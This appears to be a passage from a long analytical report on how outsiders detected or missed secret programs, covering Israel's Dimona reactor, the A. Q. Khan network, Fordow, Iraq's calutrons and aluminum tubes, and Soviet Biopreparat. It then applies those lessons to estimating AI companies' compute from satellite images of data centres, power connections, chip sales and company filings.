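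Some of the mistakes were failures to pass evidence on, rather than failures to collect or interpret it. In the case of the Norwegian memorandum, an American official had the information and someone wrote it down correctly, but it never reached the people who could have used it. The State Department also filed Bergmann's remarks of April 1958 under research and development instead of nuclear energy, where a specialist would have looked.

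The analysts' clearest misreading was of Bergmann's "experimental reactor", but it was understandable. Work at Soreq had started three months earlier, so an Israeli official might mention an experimental reactor whether or not a secret one existed. Before anyone knew about Dimona, the remark was only weak evidence of a secret reactor, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The heavy water was a better clue, because Soreq used ordinary water. Combined with Israel's 1956 request, it should have made somebody ask what reactor it was for.

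Another report, from what the post-mortem calls "special intelligence sources", mentioned the Negev site in mid-1959. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* quotes the explanation that the report was neglected because other information in the same item was "demonstrably untrue". That was a reason, perhaps a good one, to trust the report less, but not much of a reason to leave the site unchecked, since the report could still have been right about the site and checking would have taken little effort.

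There were also failures of collection. When the Americans heard the businessman's story in the summer of 1960, they apparently had no independent source to confirm it, and they gave their follow-up questions low priority. The naval attaché asked about the wrong town, and the British government did not tell Washington about the heavy water, although some of its officials had wanted to.

The post-mortem does not mention the U-2, which makes its verdict less secure than it looks. Its classification was fairly low, so the most sensitive material may have been left out or put in another version. If the 1958 photographs reached Eisenhower, the photographic center had collected the evidence and interpreted it correctly, and it would be unclear why nobody acted. In the 1990s, Avner Cohen interviewed several people who suspected that officials sympathetic to Israel had held information back, and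 others who believed that Eisenhower had decided not to interfere. The released documents don't settle the matter.

Cohen and Burr argue that if the United States had found the Dimona site a year or two earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project while it was still fragile.

### The plant underground

The most closely guarded secret at Dimona was the separation plant, which was six stories tall and underground. Jewish Virtual Library reports that it was not part of the official agreement between the French and Israeli governments. Israel bought it in a separate deal with the French company Saint-Gobain, which kept working on it after President Charles de Gaulle ended the French government's involvement in 1960.

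U.S. officials disagreed about such a plant from the beginning. At a White House meeting on December 19, 1960, Eisenhower's science adviser said there was some doubt that Dimona was for weapons, because it was unclear whether the site had one. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that his people believed it did, and that it would make no sense for Israel to do only "part of the job". Israel did plan to have such a plant at Dimona, but it was still years from completion.

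Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, introduced 20 documents on Dimona. One is a report by the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee dated December 2, 1960, six days before the famous estimate. It is the only known American intelligence report of the period to state outright that the project included a plutonium separation plant. Later reports treated the matter as unsettled, or as something that would need a new Israeli decision. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call the disappearance of this finding a mystery. Part of the explanation may be that the 1960 report did not say how the committee knew, so later analysts would have had no way to judge its evidence.

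Inspections did no better than photographs, even though they put experts inside the buildings. American scientists visited eight times between 1961 and 1969, and the visits became regular after President John F. Kennedy pressed Israel to accept them. The first team believed that "nothing had been concealed from them", according to Haaretz. Israel was already building a separation plant when the 1964 team visited, but the team concluded that Israel would still have to construct one and would therefore need two or three years to build a bomb after deciding to do so.

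The Israelis controlled what the visitors saw. Cohen and Burr describe weeks of preparation before each visit, with the underground plant hidden and other equipment disguised so that the reactor looked like a research project. Brown (1965), an Atomic Energy Commission official, forwarded to Congress a report on the January 1965 visit. The three inspectors had asked to start on a Friday afternoon, but their hosts objected that this would mean telling many more people about the visit, and gave them Saturday instead. The inspectors spent ten and a half hours at the site, had to leave their cameras in the car, and cut some discussions short to get through the minimum they had planned. They found no separation plant but warned that Israel could build a small one inside an existing building within perhaps two years.

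The inspectors who visited Dimona in the spring of 1966 were thorough by ordinary standards. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) describes their search for signs of plutonium separation. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, so a plant that dissolves it needs thick shielding and waste storage. The waste evaporator was surrounded by only 18 inches of ordinary concrete, too little for this purpose, and the buried waste tanks were unused. The room once set aside for a pilot separation plant measured about 20 by 40 feet and held air filters.

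The inspectors also audited the uranium. According to the records, Dimona had received 40.96 metric tons. The inspectors accounted for 40.98, partly by counting pieces and partly from what they took to be the original records, and the difference was too small to cause concern. But such an audit can detect only losses of uranium listed in the records. Israel had bought another 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina, and nobody at Dimona admitted to knowing where it was. The inspectors recognized that the staff could run this material through the reactor between visits. They saw a "bare possibility" that the reactor had already made about 3 kilograms of plutonium, but thought it much more probable that they had seen a research reactor with startup problems.

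The inspectors read too much into the missing signs. They would have found thin shielding, empty tanks and tidy accounts whether Israel had no separation plant or had hidden one and prepared carefully for their visit. They considered deliberate deception by the Israelis but judged it unlikely. They also urged intelligence agencies to keep the entire country under surveillance for another reactor or a separation plant, but the separation plant was beneath the site they had just visited.

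Overhead surveillance could not make up for this. *Corona Imagery of Dimona*, a GlobalSecurity.org page, documents a 1965 excavation at the site with pictures from an American reconnaissance satellite. Like the excavations of 1958, it could have been for many things. The U.S. Embassy in Tel Aviv instead compared Dimona's facilities with Israel's research needs and found that few of them matched. To staff the site as well as Israel's best-equipped laboratories, the country would have needed about three times as many professional nuclear scientists as it had. This staffing estimate was good evidence about the site's purpose.

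In February 1967 several Israelis told the embassy that Israel had finished, or was about to finish, a separation plant at Dimona and could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. Hughes (1967), the State Department's intelligence chief, assessed their claims in *Nuclear Developments*, a memorandum that was also part of the 2024 release, and could neither prove nor disprove them. Hughes had no physical evidence but found the claims plausible, and noted that Israel could install a small plant in 12 to 18 months without any construction visible from outside. A larger plant that one source described seemed impossible to conceal within the complex as the inspectors had seen it in 1966. Hughes doubted that Israel could have a bomb so soon and wanted another inspection as quickly as possible.

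The inspectors returned in late April. In their preliminary report, they stated that Dimona had no separation plant, finished or under construction. About a month later, as war with its Arab neighbors approached, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices, using plutonium cores made at Dimona. Outsiders learned of this only in 2017, when a main participant's testimony was published after his death.

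## Purchases and factories that could have had another use

A government that wants a secret weapon usually has to buy equipment and put it somewhere. A procurement trace is evidence of what a program buys or ships, such as an order, a customs form or a crate on a ship. Norway's sale of heavy water to Israel left this kind of trace. A site trace is a visible feature of the place where the work happens, such as an excavation, a fence or a power line.

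Purchases and factories are often ambiguous evidence of a weapons program, because ordinary industry buys much of the same equipment and puts up similar buildings. A specific trace, meaning one that would rarely appear without a weapons program, has a high likelihood ratio. The bomb debris of 1949 was specific, but few purchases or buildings are nearly as specific.

### Centrifuge parts on the BBC China

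Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapon-grade uranium contains about 90%. A gas centrifuge increases the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outward and the lighter ones collect nearer the center. Each machine raises the share only slightly, so a plant needs thousands of them.

A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment program, sold enrichment technology abroad through a network of suppliers and middlemen. Libya ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* estimates that this meant buying or making about a million parts, many of which came from a factory in Malaysia. The network favored countries with weak export controls, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. It sent sensitive components there with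 papers that misstated the final user, then secretly shipped them on.

In late September 2003 American and British intelligence learned that a German freighter, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The German government and the shipping company helped divert it to southern Italy, where officials seized the cargo in early October. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reports that the ship's manifest did not list the parts and that the ship was less than two days from Libya.

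A customs officer who opened a single box of the cargo might have seen only well-made metal parts from a company with good reason to sell them. Malaysian police said the boxes bore the name of Scope, a company whose parent firm supplied specialized tools to the oil industry, and many industries use centrifuges of some kind, as The Washington Times (2004) noted. The full cargo was much harder to explain, because it contained thousands of parts that fitted a known centrifuge design, were left off the manifest and were bound for a country with no civilian enrichment industry.

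The boxes of parts were excellent evidence, but it took spies to find them. The *Case Study* of Libya by President George W. Bush's commission on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (WMD) credits the penetration of Khan's network. By 2000 that work had revealed shipments of centrifuge technology destined for Libya. Even so, the seized consignment was the fourth from the Malaysian factory. Another shipment, from Turkey, reached Libya in March 2004, months after inspectors had started work there, and Western agencies learned of it because Libya told inspectors, according to Business Recorder.

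Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programs on December 19, 2003. The commission considered the seizure a critical factor in that decision. The Arms Control Association reports that a senior American intelligence official disagreed at the time, because talks with Libya had already been going on for a while.

The purchases were a poor guide to Libya's progress. American analysts knew fairly accurately what Libya owned, but misjudged what Libya could do with it. In 1999 they thought Libya could have a weapon by 2015. Two years later, after new intelligence, they changed the date to 2007, which inspections later showed to be unrealistic. The commission concluded that analysts had received so many reports about purchases that they came to equate buying parts with being able to make them work.

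### The tunnel at Fordow

In 2002 the world learned that Iran was building an underground enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran had to let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). American officials reasoned that if Iran wanted a bomb, it would now build another plant that the inspectors didn't know about, so they looked for one. They found one at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, and watched it for several years. In September 2009 Iran, apparently aware that the secret was out, sent the IAEA a vague letter about the plant. A few days later, on September 25, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence.

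In The White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), a reporter asked officials why they had waited, and one replied that at an early stage such a site "could have multiple uses". Fordow was hard to identify early on. The imagery analyst Paul Brannan said that in 2004 and 2005 it looked like many other tunnel sites belonging to the Iranian military, which had "hundreds of these", according to IPS's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009). If there were 300 such tunnels and one was for centrifuges, a photograph of a tunnel would leave the odds at 299 to 1 against it being the right one.

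The site's purpose became easier to identify as construction went on. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* dates its high confidence to early 2009, when Iran was installing the infrastructure that centrifuges need. The Americans also had sources other than photographs. The White House official said that they had had information about the site's purpose "from the very beginning" and were waiting for construction to progress far enough to match it.

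The plant's most telling feature was its small size. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with 54,000 planned for Natanz, which was too few to keep a power reactor in fuel but enough for roughly one bomb a year. A plant ten times larger would have been easier to defend as a civilian project.

Iran's innocent explanation for Fordow was that it was a backup in case somebody attacked Natanz. A country that feared air strikes might well build a small plant inside a mountain and keep quiet about it, but the dates fitted Iran's account badly. Iran claimed that work on the plant had begun in the second half of 2007, which was convenient because in March of that year it had stopped accepting a rule that required it to declare new plants early. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reports that the IAEA's satellite images showed construction in 2002 and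 2004, and continuously from 2006.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed* suggested that those early images may have shown an ordinary military tunnel that Iran later converted. This was a fair reading of the images, but it turned out to be wrong. In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents, which according to FDD (2019) showed that Iran had started building the site as early as 2002 to make weapon-grade uranium. Outsiders had found the plant and identified the machines it was for, but the Institute's *Summary of Report* concludes that, as far as the Institute could determine, Western intelligence had not known of this original purpose.

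### Iraq's calutrons

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq put much of its uranium enrichment effort into calutrons. A calutron shoots a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, abandoned them as inefficient and later published much of the technology.

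In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, they reached this judgment because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. Like the inspectors at Dimona, the analysts had given too much weight to the absence of signs. After the Gulf War they learned that the program went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization".

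Building calutrons takes iron, copper, vacuum pumps and power supplies. Iraq would have bought plenty of all of these for its factories and electricity grid even if it had not wanted a bomb. Its main calutron plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, also lacked features that analysts might have looked for. It had no security fence of its own because it stood inside a larger military zone, and its electricity came through a buried cable from a substation several kilometers away. IAEA inspectors visited in May 1991 but did not establish what the plant was for.

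A calutron itself is a specific sign of uranium enrichment, since hardly anyone needs a machine of that kind and size for anything else. But Iraq's calutrons were indoors. In June 1991, after a defector had described the program, inspectors photographed trucks hauling the equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to large enrichment programs when faced with evidence of enrichment components. It gave a fuller account only after the official who had overseen the concealment defected in 1995.

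### The aluminum tubes

The surprise of 1991 influenced how analysts read Iraq's purchases a decade later. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminum alloy, and obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies endorsed a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and called the tubes "compelling evidence".

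The tubes had an unusually good innocent explanation. They matched the body of an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq made in material, diameter and wall thickness. Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it used this alloy in the rockets, and fourteen other countries had used it in theirs. Iraq was making rockets whether or not it had resumed enriching uranium, so it would probably have ordered the tubes in either case. The order was therefore very weak evidence of a nuclear program, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

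The analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could be used in a centrifuge, and every agency agreed that they could. But this covers only half of the ratio, and the evidence even for that half was weak. Tests at Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory, indicated that centrifuges made from the tubes would work poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, many more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever operated.

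Other clues were also weak. The joint estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 per tube as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes with looser specifications. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement was little evidence either way. Analysts also pointed to purchases of magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, but these were all dual-use.

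The commission regards the purpose of the tubes as a largely technical question, with facts that analysts knew or could have found out. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly judged that they were not, although the Energy Department still believed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

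After the invasion, American investigators found no sign that Iraq had tried to revive the program after 1991. They did find that Iraq had demanded better tubes than its rockets seemed to need, while accepting worse ones from its own factories. They attributed this to bureaucracy and to engineers who tightened the specifications for fear of being blamed for inaccurate rockets. An outsider could hardly have guessed that explanation, which is a reason not to treat every oddity in an order as a sign of a hidden purpose.

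### Technologies for hiding and finding

Traces like these may become rarer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a race between technologies that help a country build a bomb unnoticed and technologies that help others detect it. The first group includes 3D printing, computer-controlled machining, simulation and AI. A country that can print its own centrifuge parts does not have to order them from a foreign factory, and AI might replace some of the specialists it would otherwise need. The second group includes daily commercial satellite images, heat sensors and software that looks for suspicious patterns in trade records.

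Allison and Herzog expect concealment to improve steadily, because companies develop the underlying tools for ordinary customers. Detection, by contrast, has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's program led to broader inspection powers for the IAEA, and the exposure of Khan's network led to better analysis of trade and shipping data.

Their model gives each side a score, and the difference between the scores determines the chance of detection:

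proliferator's advantage = concealment score − detection score

Concealment starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120. Detection starts at 50 and rises by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. On average, a country somewhere in the world starts a secret program once every 20 years. The country is almost certain to be caught while detection is well ahead, but the chance of being caught drops to 10% once concealment is well ahead.

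The model's result depends almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. In the slowest scenario this happens after 6.27 years, leaving 3.73 years of the decade. At 0.05 attempts a year, with 90% going unnoticed, that gives an average of about 0.17 undetected attempts, or a 16% chance of at least one. In the fast scenario, where concealment technology initially doubles every seven months, concealment overtakes detection after about a year and the chance rises to 33%. Large, early investments in detection nearly eliminate the risk in the slowest scenario but barely reduce it in the fast one. Without those investments, the chance in the fast scenario reaches 76% if countries also become bolder as detection weakens.

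Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and the scores are assumptions. They support their rate of one attempt every 20 years partly by counting the secret programs that came to light after 1991, which leaves out any that are still secret. A single detection score also combines the ability to see more with the ability to tell innocent activity from guilty activity. Daily photographs of several hundred Iranian tunnels would have been of limited help in identifying Fordow if the tunnels all looked alike.

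### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian developer of medicines and vaccines and did some of that work too. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had employed about 30,000 people.

From outside, its institutes looked much as they would have if the cover story had been completely true. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory that studies plague needs sealed rooms and air filters for either purpose. In its review of Libya, the WMD Commission found that biological facilities have few features that distinguish them in images or by other technical means. Even after Libya admitted inspectors, every suspect biological site they visited had a legitimate civilian use, and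 the commission still could not confirm whether Libya had had the weapons program that analysts suspected.

An accident gave outsiders some evidence in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but some independent scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Anthrax occurs in livestock, and people can catch it from infected meat.

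Contaminated meat should cause mainly intestinal disease, in households scattered wherever people bought it, while a leak should damage the lungs of people who were downwind on a particular day. Outsiders had neither the autopsies nor a map of the victims, so the argument lasted more than a decade. Two Russian pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples that showed victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility. Animals had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown that way on April 2, 1979. Contaminated meat would almost never produce such a pattern.

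This evidence was as specific as the fission products of 1949, but it had stayed in local hospitals and families' memories. It also revealed little about Biopreparat, because the Sverdlovsk facility belonged to the Ministry of Defense.

People revealed the program's purpose, which had not been clear from the buildings alone. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and their hosts said that suspicious equipment was for defensive research. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

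When a weapons factory looks like a civilian one, investigators need insiders to tell them what it is for. Relying on insiders is risky, though, because visiting or photographing the buildings does little to check their stories. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nearly everything American agencies thought they knew about mobile biological weapons factories there came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

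### Size, and the comparison with AI

The largest of these programs were not the easiest to expose. Libya's was far from producing a weapon, and Fordow was small for an enrichment plant. Iraq's program before 1991 employed thousands of people and the Soviet one tens of thousands, yet both stayed largely hidden for years. Five selected cases can't establish a general rule, and the Soviet Union was harder to spy on than Libya. Still, size might not make a program easier to expose, because one that consists of ordinary-looking laboratories can expand by adding more of them. Outsiders had a strong case when they found something the innocent explanation could not easily account for, such as centrifuge parts left off a manifest or a plant too small for civilian use, and they usually needed an informant to find it.

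Biopreparat is the closest of these cases to AI acceleration. An institute could switch from vaccines to weapons without looking any different from outside. Similarly, an AI company can move chips from serving customers to running experiments, or hand more of its research to an internal model, in buildings that outsiders already know about. Chip purchases, like orders for fermenters, show how much capacity an organization has much better than they show how it uses that capacity.

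AI acceleration differs from secret weapons programs in several ways, some of which make it harder to judge. Outsiders wanted to know whether Biopreparat was making weapons at all, and Pasechnik could answer that from personal knowledge. An employee of an AI company may believe that research has doubled in speed and be wrong, because the speedup is difficult to measure even with full access. Faster research also does not have to release anything that outsiders could detect, like the anthrax spores at Sverdlovsk.

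Other differences make AI companies easier to observe from outside. Biopreparat had no customers for its weapons, while AI companies sell models that anyone can test. Growing a dangerous microbe takes fairly modest equipment, but AI research at the leading companies uses so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can at least estimate how much compute each company has.

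## What data centers and power use show about AI

Epoch AI compiles a public database of large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and what companies choose to disclose. By late November 2026, it covered 96 sites. The database shows roughly how much a determined outsider can learn about AI companies' compute.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff find a site, then estimate its power capacity and the number of chips inside. Most leads come from news reports, company announcements and other databases. For example, after The New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, the staff searched images of Madison County and found freshly cleared land and buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

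A data center looks much like a warehouse from above, so Epoch AI checks for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Warehouses don't need all three, so finding them together is strong evidence of a data center.

The chips themselves are indoors, but nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and the owner has to install enough cooling to remove it. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The calculation is:

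IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site listed a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

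Most estimates are less accurate than that. Judging by the manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimates with a reference value, such as one based on a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that value. This test favors the model, because Epoch AI had used the same data to tune it. Epoch AI now expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for an estimate of 100 MW means roughly 70 to 140 MW.

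Misidentifying a structure can cause a much larger error, as could have happened with the unfinished cylinder in the Dimona photographs. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got a power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The last step is to convert power into compute. When a company has not disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. Then:

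number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of each chip ÷ speed of an H100)

An H100-equivalent is a unit for counting different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip. For a recent Nvidia server, the overhead is 1.74, so the site needs 1.74 watts for every watt that goes to the AI chips.

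Photographs contribute nothing directly to this last step, and the chip counts are only as accurate as the sales data behind them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz objected in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to determine from images. The study accepts that nobody can see the chips, but defends imagery as a way to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this verdict is not independent, but it seems right.

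### OpenAI's site at Abilene

The eight-building campus at Abilene, Texas, shows how the method works when there is plenty of evidence. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of each building, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW, which includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power at 103 MW per building, a figure reported by the developer, Crusoe.

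Epoch AI assumes that the first building holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips. That works out to about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and networking. The building's estimated compute is 127,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. Eight such buildings total 824 MW and about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

It is harder to tell when a building starts working. Contractors began clearing land for the first two buildings in May 2024. By September 2025 the first building had its cooling equipment and neatly parked cars outside, while trucks and construction machinery still surrounded the second. Epoch AI counted the cars as one sign that the first building was running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but Oracle announced in April that only 200 MW was operational, which matches the capacity of two buildings. In September an Oracle executive told investors that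 the company had delivered six buildings with a total of 618 MW, or 103 MW each.

The opening date is less certain for the final two buildings, which account for a quarter of the site's listed capacity. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 had needed another seven months, so it expected the last buildings to open around November 1. But its own timeline shows Building 3 opening in late May, eight months after the September image, which would move the estimate to late November.

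Forecasts made a year earlier were too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would reach 1 GW of total power in July 2026, but six buildings at 147 MW each had reached only about 880 MW by September. It also forecast that Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, would pass 1 GW in February, but the site was still well short in April. Delays of a few months are normal for construction projects of this size, but anyone using these forecasts to track how fast a company is adding compute would be wrong by the same few months.

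### The largest sites and what is missing

Epoch AI gave these estimates for four of the largest sites in late November 2026:

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
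| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-most compute, presumably because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there. The ranking is also less certain than the exact figures make it look. In an undated version of the database, Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW. That is about a third above the figure in the table, a difference within the usual margin of error.

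The growth of the largest sites is much easier to establish than their ranking. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about eleven times as much compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, or growth of about 3.3× and 2.3× a year. Compute has grown faster largely because newer chips do more computing per watt. Builders have also planned larger sites. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI expects a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

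The 96 sites have a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, but Epoch AI estimates that they contain 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% chance that the true share is between 30% and 79%. It calculates the share by comparing the chips it has located with estimates of all chips sold. Most of the sites are in the United States. Sites under 100 MW are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

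The database covered 13 sites and about 15% of global compute in November 2025, and its coverage has improved quickly since. Some of the apparent growth in the database therefore comes from better searching. The gaps matter more for a single company than for the world, because a company's largest campus may be well documented while much of its other compute is in rented space that nobody has connected to it.

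### Horinger, a test in China

American permits and investor calls make Abilene unusually easy to study. China discloses less, but in November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of a campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, run by Huawei, the country's largest AI chip developer. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that the campus had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about 7% as many as Colossus 2.

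The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, one building had three cooling towers and another had no visible cooling. The buildings in the south zone had many more cooling units on their roofs. AI servers often use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary servers, and so need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye left out the north zone. In the other two zones, they found four apparently finished buildings with cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

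Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* concluded that three of the four buildings were running. One satellite image appeared to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which can appear when a satellite records different colors a fraction of a second apart, because a spinning fan moves slightly in between. The paper also used parked cars and a local government notice about the fourth building as evidence.

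The database lists 170 MW for the three working buildings and a projected 216 MW once the fourth opens. These figures are lower than 286 MW because Epoch AI assumes about 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the wider Horinger development. A photograph of the roof can show how much equipment a building could cool, but not how many racks are empty.

The type of chip matters even more. Cottier and Bye inferred that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, based on estimates of Huawei's sales and an assumed four months between sale and installation. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. An analyst who wrongly assumed that Horinger got as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2 would have estimated about 200,000 H100-equivalents from the same 170 MW, instead of 81,000.

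The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a nearly fourfold spread. Even the upper end is only about 13% of the estimate for Colossus 2. The study therefore supports its main conclusion, that the gap is large, much better than it supports any exact figure for the site.

Horinger, however, tested whether a site could be measured, not whether a hidden one could be found. Officials held a ceremony when land clearing began, and Huawei published documents about the servers. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is some evidence against the existence of a much larger site, but its strength depends on how likely their search was to find one.

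### Chip sales, power, heat and accounts

Sales figures can put an upper bound on hidden compute, because every chip in a hidden data center came from a supplier. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. Without locating any data centers, an outsider could use such an estimate to limit how much computing power Huawei's chips could supply. But sales figures alone don't show where the chips went or who is renting them.

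A site's grid connection limits how much power it can draw. At Abilene, a 200 MW substation could supply the first two buildings, but the rest of the campus needed a second substation of 1 GW. The size of the connection can understate a site's total power when the company also generates its own. At Colossus 2, for example, the developer installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

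Heat can show whether a finished data center is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's thermal satellite images, which have a resolution of 3.5 meters, often reveal a site starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. The claim is plausible, since a working data center has to release its heat, but SatVu is promoting images it sells.

Company accounts can state how many chips a data center has, which photographs do not show. SpaceX disclosed in a filing for its share offering that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 Nvidia chips and 210 MW of power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 239 MW. Images from the previous month showed 121 chillers that could support about 200 MW, so the two kinds of evidence roughly agreed. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking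 rose from 0.7% of US GDP to 1.4% in early 2026, but this total does not show how much compute each company gained.

Before most of these sites existed, researchers had proposed using such records to enforce international agreements. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed five methods that a government could use without another country's consent: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They considered infrared images a particularly promising form of remote sensing. They also reasoned that a government that could measure the electricity reaching a data center could estimate how many operations its chips had performed. They noted that economists had already used energy consumption to check China's reported economic growth.

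Wasil and colleagues wanted to detect data centers and training runs that violated an agreement. The evidence from Abilene and Horinger suggests that governments could detect a prohibited data center reasonably well if it were large. To detect a prohibited training run, even inspectors inside the building would probably need chips that log their activity. Wasil and colleagues also warned that coarse energy readings might reveal only large violations.

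### What the chips are doing

None of these records shows whether the chips are training a model, running experiments or serving customers. A building needs the same fans and substation for all three. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center includes sites that do any of these, and one site can do all three at once or split its chips between several companies.

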